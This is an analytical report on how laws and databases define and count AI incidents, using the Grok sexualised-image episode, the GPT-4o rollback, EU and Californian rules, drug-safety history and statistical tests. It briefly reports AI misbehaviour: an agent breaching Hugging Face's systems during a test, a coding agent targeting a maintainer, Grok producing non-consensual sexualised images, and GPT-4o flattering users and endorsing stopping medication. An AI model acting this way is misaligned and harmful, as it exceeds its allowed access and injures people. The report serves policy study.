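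Atherton and McGregor call these exclusions presumptions, and editors have made exceptions. Incident 1253, for example, covers OpenAI's disclosure about users with possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, although the disclosure identified no individual event. The database's total therefore depends partly on when editors make exceptions.

California's "single incident" requirement is a greater obstacle to counting diffuse harm. If a chatbot worsened the health of thousands of people in separate conversations over a year, the harm would be difficult to call a single incident. The other three criteria would not obviously apply either, because nobody stole the model, the developer kept control of it, and it deceived nobody about its controls. Under SB 53, an injury to one person can count when a model escapes control, while a much larger total harm from ordinary use may not.

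New York's reporting form is also hard to use for ongoing harms, which may have no single date. Reports must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

### Europe's draft guidance

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act, with a reporting template, on September 26, 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Act does not define "incident", so *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

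This meaning could exclude a system that harms people while working as designed. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to be agreeable, and it agrees with a user's delusions. The company could argue that the chatbot behaved as intended, though a regulator might answer that the behaviour was unexpected. The AI Incident Database counts harmful use of a tool even if the tool worked properly, so the question does not arise there.

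The draft covers harm to health more broadly. Serious harm includes psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning and any condition that requires hospitalisation, even if only one person is affected. A footnote adds that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale of the harm, but the draft does not explain how to combine many minor harms into a serious one.

By contrast, Article 3(49) doesn't require a breach of rights law to be serious, but the Commission reads that requirement into it. Under the draft, only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" are reportable. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive reports they had no need to act on. The draft gives no number for "large scale", so a provider that discovers 40 unfair rejections cannot tell from the draft whether to report them.

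Despite that gap, this criterion suits repeated harm better than any other part of the European definition, because it concerns a pattern. One of the draft's examples is a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, much like the credit-scoring model that Mengesha and colleagues describe. But the reporting deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a pattern that nobody has noticed would still go unreported.

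The AI Act also has a category called "widespread infringement", which seems to fit diffuse harm. It covers unlawful acts that harm, or are likely to harm, people's collective interests. The draft's examples of these interests are public health, environmental protection and the functioning of democratic institutions. Under one test, the act must affect people in at least two member states other than those where it took place or where the companies responsible are based. Under another, the same operator must commit similar infringements at the same time in at least three member states.

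However, the Commission treats a widespread infringement as reportable only if it is also a serious incident. The category therefore shortens the deadline from 15 days to two but doesn't make any more events reportable. The words "likely to harm" have little effect, since the event must already have produced a result listed in Article 3(49).

In sectors where other EU laws already set equivalent reporting rules, such as finance, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to medical devices, so the number of Article 73 reports will be a poor measure of how often medical AI injures patients.

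The Commission took comments on its draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents until November 7, 2025 and planned to publish a final version, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). It appears not to have done so. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still described the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, after the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026.

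Those amendments also affect when the duty begins, which was originally August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the main obligations on their providers. These rules and obligations now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

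The postponement does not mention Article 73, and the *Article 73* page of an unofficial online edition of the EU AI Act still gives the 2026 date. Latvijas Banka says the later dates also cover incident reporting. Its reading is more plausible, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply.

Older systems may be exempt from the duty for longer. The rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An unchanged private credit-scoring model could harm people for years without its provider having to file a report.

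Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The draft guidance leaves this duty to other documents, including a code of practice. Under the July amendments, reports also go to the AI Office when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. Having these reports in one office may make it easier to notice the same failure in several countries.

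### A test on ten incidents

For their test on ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues wrote rules for deciding which ones need an international response, drawing on AI law and on practice in fields such as finance and public health. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

1. AI was a causal factor.
2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military uses.
3. The event calls for immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed. Examples are help with a chemical or biological weapon, theft of weights, and loss of control.
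4. The event shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors judge the group together.
5. The harm falls in a recognised category and reaches one of the top two of five severity levels.
6. Containing the event requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

Each incident ends in one of three outcomes: "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard".

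| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
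| Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Outside scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI not part of the causal chain |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible effects |
| Pro-Kremlin websites that seeded AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible effects |

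The rules worked best for severe events with a clear start and an identifiable role for AI. The deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified for escalation only because assessors could group many smaller events. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, and any one of them might have scored as minor or moderate.

Even after grouping, neither incident reached the required severity level in any single category of harm. Both were one level too low in several categories, and the scale had no method for adding categories together. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both passed the severity criterion. The assessors apparently used their own judgment that the total harm was severe, which weakens the result as evidence that the criteria themselves work.

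The test also cannot measure sensitivity or specificity, because there was no independent list of which incidents should escalate. The researchers designed the criteria and chose the incidents themselves. They acknowledge that ten incidents is a small sample and that other assessors might judge the incidents differently.

From the exercise and from their reading of existing laws, Gomez and colleagues describe four patterns that lead to missed incidents:

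- **Waiting for harm.** A developer may see someone steal a model's weights, but any injury will happen where the developer cannot observe it.
- **Judging each event alone.** Many minor harms never reach the threshold, whatever their total.
- **Thresholds that nobody can test.** A developer's data do not show whether an event infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights.
- **Requiring a discrete event.** A standing condition has no onset to report.

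They conclude that better triggers will not help until people agree on definitions and collect the necessary data. For example, they note that OpenAI publishes figures on users with possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, while Anthropic publishes figures on conversations with "disempowerment potential". The categories overlap only partly, so nobody can combine the two figures or set one threshold for both. This argument is convincing despite the small test, because it depends on what a threshold needs in order to work rather than on the ten outcomes.

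Their account of California's law is less reliable. They cite Section 1107, which opens the Labor Code chapter on reports by employees, but the rules for developers start at Section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code, as the summary in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows. They also write that theft of weights qualifies if it causes property damage, but the definition Sidhu and colleagues quote mentions only death or bodily injury. The Labor Code chapter may contain a different version. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes wording that refers to a "foundation model" and continues after "bodily injury".

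More seriously, Gomez and colleagues present the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as if they applied to the whole definition, when they apply only where it refers to catastrophic risk. They argue that a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm would fall into a gap below both thresholds. The gap is real, but lowering the thresholds might not close it. California limits catastrophic risk to deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and its other harm criteria require death or bodily injury, so the breach could still fall outside the definition however many people it distressed.

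### How wide should a definition be?

One reason to prefer a narrow definition is the need for clear reporting duties. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill as a whole "would impose broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. Lawmakers responded largely by aligning the text with California's. The Commission's "large scale" filter similarly aims to protect authorities from reports they cannot use. A company facing penalties might otherwise report every doubtful event, and a serious one could get lost among them.

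The argument for wider definitions is that narrow ones can exclude alarming incidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had done it during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for stronger requirements to share information. Under California's definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a breach that injures nobody can fall outside that criterion.

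*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the same breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the breach. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Unless the Commission specifies what counts as one incident, the two companies could give accurate figures that can't be compared.

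Part of this dispute comes from confusing wide definitions with vague ones. The EU's rights criterion is wide and hard to test, and California's catastrophic-risk thresholds are narrow and relatively easy to test, but a definition can be both fairly wide and testable. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on technology failures at financial firms, uses several measurable thresholds. Gomez and colleagues list more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two member states, and a cost above €100,000. An event can qualify even if nobody dies, and a bank can check the thresholds against its own records.

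How broad a definition should be also depends on the consequences of a report. The AI Incident Database can accept minor and disputed harms because inclusion carries no penalty and its editors do not claim to settle who was at fault. A legislature that copied the database's definition into a law with fines would create the uncertainty Hochul objected to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that earlier proposals for reporting systems had conflicting goals and designs, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed which designs suit which circumstances.

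Broader definitions would help most with moderate harms that happen as recognisable events, such as a data breach that distresses its victims. They would help much less with diffuse harm. California could lower its threshold from 50 people to one and still miss the 50 extra relapses, because no single incident caused them.

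## One incident or many when a failure repeats across users

A legal threshold for a "single incident" means little until someone decides what counts as one incident. A case definition does this by setting a unit of counting, which matters most for repeated harm.

On New Year's Day 2026, a 23-year-old student named Maddie found that two strangers had used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to sexualise a photo of her. One had asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and the other had then asked for something more revealing, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). A database could count two incidents if its unit is the image or the offender, or one if its unit is the victim. It could also combine her case with thousands of others by counting the deployment (Grok's account on X), the root cause (whatever allowed Grok to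 comply) or the software release that introduced image editing.

### Counting the Grok images

Requests for such images surged on December 31, 2025, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X over nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

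Several researchers estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues did so for the New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample, and The Decoder reported the results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, analysed an earlier sample for the research group AI Forensics. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours.

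| Researcher | Period | Images counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% of 20,000 images, scaled up to 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Oh | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | 6,700 an hour |

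CCDH and the Times started from similar totals (4.6 million and 4.4 million images), so most of the gap between their results comes from what they counted. The Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while CCDH included men and children and treated swimwear as sexualised.

Gomez and colleagues describe 6,700 sexualised images an hour as the peak and attribute the figure to AI Forensics, but it is Oh's average for a single day. The Times estimate is about 8,300 an hour over nine days, and CCDH's is about 11,400 over eleven. Oh's definition does not explain her lower figure, because she classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, the highest share of all. If that share applied to the day she studied, her sample contained about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, while the Times total averages more than 20,000. She either captured fewer of the images or chose a quieter day.

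None of these definitions requires evidence that the person in the picture objected, yet the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes CCDH's 3 million images as non-consensual. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) did look for non-consensual intimate images and found them in about 3% of 50,000 image-generation conversations. A share of conversations is not comparable with a share of images, so this figure doesn't refute the others, but it shows how much the choice of harm and unit can matter.

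The estimate for children is less certain than the overall total. CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that likely showed children, and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add further uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images, which treats the middle of that range as a minimum.

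Counting images is useful for checking whether a safeguard works, but it is a poor measure of how many people need help, because one person may appear in hundreds of images. Support services and courts need a count of victims, and nobody has published one. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of images, so most victims were probably ordinary users.

Police and platform moderators need to count offenders. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, some of them innocent, came from 8,500 users. An analyst can scale up the image count in proportion to the sample size, but not the user count, because some of the images in a larger sample would come from users already counted.

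Counting incidents by deployment shows where a failure continues. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January. Meanwhile, people were using Grok Imagine, a separate image and video tool, to make far more explicit material. Counting by deployment would have shown that the failure continued in Grok Imagine, which a count of images on X would have missed.

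Counting incidents by root cause would tell a regulator how many separate faults need fixing, but the cause may be disputed. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026 over sexualized images made with Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the companies had stripped out standard safeguards, which would be a single cause for all the images. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that responded for Grok, blamed "bad actors" who misused the tool, which could mean a separate cause for each offender.

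### A release with known dates

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, is a case with clearer boundaries. In April 2025 users complained that the new version flattered them, and some reported that it encouraged people to stop taking medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) date the release to the third week of April and the completed rollback to April 29. OpenAI says it released the update on April 25 and began the rollback on April 28.

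Despite the small disagreement over dates, the release is a natural unit because OpenAI made one change to one model and reversed it within days. The company could count from its logs how many people used the model during that period. Nobody knows how many of them stopped taking medication or became more deluded, so an investigator cannot count victims, but can still record one incident and compare users' conversations before, during and after it.

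The incident includes only the effects of what the update changed. If the previous version also flattered users, though less, harm from its flattery is not part of the incident. Effects that began in April but surfaced in June are included, even though the model responsible was no longer in use by then.

Release dates work less well for Grok. Virginia's lawsuit says that image generation and editing reached all users in December 2025, but the surge began only when Musk promoted the feature. The end is also unclear. X limited image generation to paying users on January 8. On January 14 xAI, then Grok's developer, announced that it was blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

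### Variants in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database introduced "variants" to deal with failures that repeat. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, feared that editors would be overwhelmed by having to process every event separately. In their example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, the first known misidentification of a Palestinian would be an incident, and each later one would be a variant of it. The first variant of incident 1329 could be numbered "AIID:1329.1".

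The database's current guide, by Atherton and McGregor, sets out the decision in steps:

1. If a source describes an event already in the database, editors attach it to that record as another report. This includes later lawsuits, investigations and revised victim counts.
2. If it describes a separate event with the same AI system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms, editors consider making it a variant.
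3. If the people involved, system, mechanism, setting or harm differ in an important way, editors create a new incident and can link it to the old one.
4. If there is no qualifying event, editors file the source as an issue or leave it out.

Editors don't have to follow the second step when grouping events would hide distinct victims, places or responses. If the system involved in either event is unknown, the guide recommends linking the events rather than treating one as a variant of the other.

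Under these rules, someone could submit each Grok image after the first as a variant. However, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329*, the main record, has 29 reports and lists no variants. The editors seem to have relied on a rule for campaigns, which lets them keep one record for a large episode and another for a part of it that is separately documented and useful to find. The guide warns them against creating a record for every image in a campaign. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1385* covers sexualised images of Renée Good, whom a federal immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis. The editors describe it in a note as part of Incident 1329.

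So the AI Incident Database holds two records of the matter, one inside the other. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which builds its entries automatically from news reports, has at least nine entries. One of them, *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026), covers Indonesia's decision to block Grok. In the AI Incident Database, that decision would count as a response to the existing incident. The monitor's larger total therefore partly reflects how many governments reacted.

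### The financial-sector rule

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes financial firms group related failures when they decide what to report. The details are in Delegated Regulation 2024/1772. A technology failure is "major" if it affects critical services and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that could cause data loss or meets at least two of six criteria:

- **Clients and transactions:** the failure affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the relevant financial counterparts, or more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions. Harm to a client or counterpart that the firm considers especially important also qualifies.
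- **Reputation:** the failure has a listed effect, such as media coverage or repeated complaints.
- **Duration:** the failure lasts more than 24 hours, or a service supporting critical functions is down for more than two hours.
- **Geography:** it affects at least two member states.
- **Data:** it damages the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of important data.
- **Cost:** costs and losses exceed €100,000, or are likely to.

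Article 8(2) covers failures that are too small to report individually. A firm must treat them as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt.

Suppose a bank with two million clients has three short payment failures in four months, all caused by the same faulty server. Each affects 40,000 clients in one country and costs €40,000, and none is major on its own. Together they cost €120,000 and, if different clients were affected each time, reach 120,000 people. The bank has then crossed the thresholds for both cost and clients affected, and must report one major incident. If the same 40,000 clients were affected each time and the bank counts each client only once, it has crossed only the cost threshold.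 The grouping rule therefore still needs to specify whether a client affected repeatedly is counted once or each time.

An AI regulator could copy much of this. The word "apparent" would let a company group events before it had proved their cause, which would have helped with Grok. A fixed window is also easy to check, although a failure that recurred every seven months would never be grouped. The client threshold would need more work. A bank's failures usually harm its clients, but a Grok image can show a person who has no account on X, and a rule that counted affected users could miss her.

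### One outbreak, many cases

Public health keeps both a single record of an outbreak and records of individual cases. US health departments report a food-borne outbreak as one event and include the number of people who fell ill. Each patient with a reportable infection, such as salmonellosis, also counts as one case in the national total. EVALI, the vaping injury, was likewise one outbreak with thousands of cases.

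The number of outbreaks and the number of cases can move in opposite directions. If a country has ten outbreaks of five people in one year and two outbreaks of 200 people in the next, outbreaks fall by 80% while cases rise from 50 to 400. Officials need to know both counts, because the fall in outbreaks suggests that fewer kitchens or factories are failing, while the rise in cases suggests that more people are getting ill.

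Investigators can produce both figures because they keep a line list, a table with one row for each patient. The equivalent for Grok would be one record for the episode and a linked table of victims, with the number of images, the dates and the version of the tool for each. X is best placed to compile it. Outsiders could estimate the number of victims by counting the people who posted the photos that users asked Grok to alter. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, almost always to someone else's post. But those figures include ordinary questions to Grok, and people also post photos of others, so the estimate would be rough.

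### Too much grouping and too little

A single entry can obscure who was harmed and when, as in the Grok record. Its title mentions minors, but its list of harmed parties includes only X users, the general public, privacy, "epistemic integrity", Renée Good and the British MP Jess Asato. A researcher who filtered the database by harmed group could miss the minors. The record is also dated December 25, 2025, because editors use the date of the earliest documented harm. A chart by year would put the whole episode in 2025, although eight of the nine days of the surge fell in 2026.

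Grouping can hide even harms that are easy to count. Paeth and colleagues cite a single record of a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. They note that investigations and reports sometimes group crashes without enough detail to separate them.

A broad record can also hide a failed fix. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation that found new images after xAI had announced its fix. If editors add this finding to the original record, the incident count stays the same. It would be more informative to start a new, linked episode whenever a failure recurs after an announced fix. Some cases would still be difficult. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Grok's website kept hosting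 such images until journalists asked about them, which is a different failure from generating new ones.

Too little grouping can hide the scale of a failure. A single Grok image would probably fall short of the severity level that Gomez and colleagues require, so an assessor could examine three million images one at a time and escalate none of them. The same would happen if a company split one failure into separate reports by country or by week. A grouping rule therefore has to specify who decides, and a regulator should be able to combine reports that a company has filed separately.

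### Adding up moderate harms

Grouping events into one incident doesn't determine their combined severity. In the stress test, the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots reached only level three even when grouped, below the required level four. Gomez and colleagues explain that distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not fit the scale's descriptions of severe harm.

Adding the levels across categories would not work because they are ranks, and two harms at level two are not necessarily as bad as one at level four. DORA takes a simpler approach and counts how many criteria an event meets. A comparable AI rule could escalate any group of events that reaches level four in one category or level three in at least two. Both difficult cases would then qualify without anyone overriding the scale.

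The rule risks double counting. An assessor could record one humiliating image as psychological harm, a privacy violation and an attack on dignity, and so reach the threshold by counting much the same injury three times. The rule would need categories that overlap as little as possible, or a requirement that the harms affect different people or have different consequences.

Public health has a more ambitious method for measuring the harm from illness. Researchers multiply the number of people affected by a severity weight and by the duration in years, then add the years of life lost to early death. If 10,000 people suffered distress with a weight of 0.1 for a tenth of a year, the total would be 100 years of healthy life. One death 60 years early would count as 60. Many moderate harms can therefore outweigh a severe one, but the result depends on weights that people have to agree on, and a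 loss of dignity may not be a loss of health. The method also needs a count of victims, which is missing for Grok.

Gomez and colleagues also propose adjusting severity for vulnerable people, such as children or users who already have psychosis. Applying this adjustment to a group of events would require the group's record to include how many victims were vulnerable.

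## Harms that show only in population data

Investigators cannot find the victims of a diffuse harm, so a table of victims is not useful. The only evidence is a total that is higher than expected.

### Two thousand extra cases among 202,000

Suppose an AI system has ten million users, and each has a 2% chance per year of some common bad outcome, such as a relapse of depression. Without the system, 200,000 would relapse in a year. The system raises the risk to 2.02%, so 202,000 relapse. As with the 50 extra relapses described earlier, nobody could single out the 2,000 extra cases. Each relapse has about a 1 in 101 chance of being one of them.

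The 2,000 is also a net figure. If the system caused 5,000 relapses and prevented 3,000 others, the total would be the same.

Whether an analyst can detect the excess depends on the number of users. Even if the risk stayed at exactly 2%, the yearly total would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 443 cases

An excess of 2,000 is about 4.5 standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce. With 100,000 users, the expected total is 2,000 and the standard deviation is 44. The excess is then 20 cases, or 0.45 standard deviations. Nobody would notice an excess that small, although the system is just as harmful to each user.

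This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the baseline exactly. If the analyst estimates it from one million people who don't use the system, the sampling error in the baseline alone amounts to about 1,400 cases among the ten million users, and the excess falls to about 1.4 standard deviations.

A larger comparison group would reduce that error but would not correct for differences between users and non-users. Suppose 10% of non-users have an existing illness that gives them a 3.8% risk of relapse, and everyone else has a risk of 1.8%. Their average risk is 2%. If 11% of users have the illness, their average risk is 2.02% even if the system harms nobody, so a 1% relative error in the baseline looks the same as the harm.

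A randomised trial avoids this problem because who uses the system is decided at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.02% at the usual level of significance, a trial would need about 7.7 million people in each group. That is far more than an ordinary medical trial could enrol, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number by releasing an update to a random selection of them first. The company would still have to find out who relapsed, which it can seldom do from its logs.

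### How researchers found the harm from rofecoxib

Drug regulators have faced this kind of harm before. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway among older people with arthritis. A doctor treating a heart attack could not tell whether the drug had caused it.

Regulators in the United States and Europe approved rofecoxib in 1999, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results of the VIGOR trial, in which 0.5% of patients taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group to serve as a baseline, so either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. At first, the prevailing explanation was that naproxen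 protected the heart.

Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002 onward. In September 2004 another trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib than with a placebo after 18 months of treatment, and Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug that month.

*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) reached a similar conclusion from the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health-care provider. The study compared the drugs taken by patients who developed serious coronary heart disease with those taken by similar patients who did not. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that there were 8,143 cases, 2,210 of them fatal. The odds of serious heart disease were 47% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a related drug, at doses up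 to 25 mg a day, and more than three and a half times as high at larger doses. One would expect the odds to rise with dose if the drug was the cause. Naproxen showed no sign of protecting the heart.

Even this comparison may have used too high a baseline. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) linked both rofecoxib and celecoxib to heart attacks in population data. If celecoxib was also harmful, comparing the two drugs would understate rofecoxib's risk.

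Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They applied the relative risks from the trials to background rates of between 7.9 and 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year. The higher background rate is 1.57 times the lower, and the higher estimate is 1.59 times the lower, so nearly all of the range comes from uncertainty about the background rate. The range leaves out uncertainty in the relative risks. The FDAnews headline, *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study*, gave only the top of the range.

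Health records might have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk before 2004, but not immediately. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* reconstructs what researchers could have seen in UK data as more patients took the drug. By the drug's second year on the market, current users had an estimated 48% higher risk of a major cardiovascular event than past users, but the data were compatible with anything from a 5% reduction to a 132% increase. By the third year, the estimate was 46%, with a range of 18% to 81%. The estimate had hardly changed, but there were now enough patients to make chance an unlikely explanation.

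Researchers would struggle to do the same for a chatbot. Kaiser had records of both which drugs people took and who developed heart disease. A chatbot's developer has the conversations, but hospitals have the medical records and usually learn of chatbot use only if a clinician writes it down. Three years is also longer than most chatbot models stay in use.

### Testing whether one group reports too often

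Analysts without linked records can still learn something from complaints. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a test for whether some group files more than its share of the reports about a system.

The analyst lists the groups of interest, such as men aged 18 to 29, and finds each group's share of all the people who used the system, written μ⁰. The group's share of the reports is μ. The analyst then chooses a factor β, such as 2, and tests two hypotheses:

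- **Null hypothesis:** μ < β·μ⁰
- **Alternative:** μ > β·μ⁰

Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who ran an ordinary test after each one would be likely to get a false alarm eventually. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking. In the simplest version, the test statistic is the number of reports from the group. After *t* reports, the test flags the group if this number exceeds:

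*t*·β·μ⁰ + *C*·√(2.07·*t*·ln(*m*(2 + log₂ *t*)²/α))

Here *m* is the number of groups and α is the accepted probability of any false alarm. The first term is the most reports the group would file on average if the null hypothesis is true, and the second is a margin for chance. Setting *C* to ½ guarantees that the probability of any false alarm is at most α. A smaller value, which depends on the size of the group, gives faster results but makes this guarantee only approximate.

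Another version works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. The test statistic is the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290. If the test raises an alarm at $290 for each of 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

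Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2. The gambler could bet so that the money grows by 40% with each report from the group and shrinks by 10% with each report from anyone else. If the group files 20% of the reports, the money tends to shrink over time. If the group files half of them, the money grows by about 12% per report and passes $290 after about 50 reports. The actual test adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

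A group may file more than its share of reports because its members are more likely to complain, even if they have not suffered more harm. If a group files β times its share of reports, and at most *b* times as many reports per harmed person as the average, its true risk is at least β/*b* times the average. Dai and colleagues give an example in which β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If *b* were 1.75, the reports would be compatible with no extra risk.

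The analyst cannot determine *b* from the reports alone, so has to assume it or estimate it from other data. The basic test also assumes that the mix of people who report stays the same over time. A burst of publicity could change that mix, although Dai and colleagues say the method can be adapted.

They applied the tests to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. Later studies had already established that young men were at the highest risk. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first:

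| β | Simple count, approximate guarantee | Simple count, strict guarantee | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.0** | 34 reports | 69 reports | 61 reports |
| **2.5** | 49 reports | 74 reports | 69 reports |
| **3.0** | 70 reports | 111 reports | 80 reports |

The alarms would have come between February 22 and April 20, 2021. For boys aged 12 to 17, an alarm would have required between 241 and 612 reports, partly because those under 16 could not get the vaccine until May.

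This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew which side effect to look for, and VAERS includes mandatory reports from health-care professionals as well as voluntary ones from patients. Complaints about an AI system would usually be less reliable.

Their second example, mortgage lending, is closer to an AI harm. They simulated complaints from rejected applicants, counting a rejection as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained. With β at 1.8, it needed an average of 4,629 to 16,425. In one simulation where applicants with worse finances complained more often, the approximate test with β at 1.6 raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average risk only 1.05 times that of all applicants.

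### Harms that reports miss

The test cannot detect a harm that users do not notice, because nobody reports it. It also cannot detect a harm that falls evenly on everyone. If the 2,000 extra relapses were spread evenly over all ten million users, each group's share of the reports would stay the same, however many people relapsed.

Suppose instead that all 2,000 extra relapses occurred among 100,000 users who had something in common. Their risk would double from 2% to 4%, and they would make up 1% of users but about 2% of relapses. The system would have caused half of the relapses in this group, compared with 1 in 101 among all users. So some harms may seem diffuse only because nobody has identified the group in which they are concentrated.

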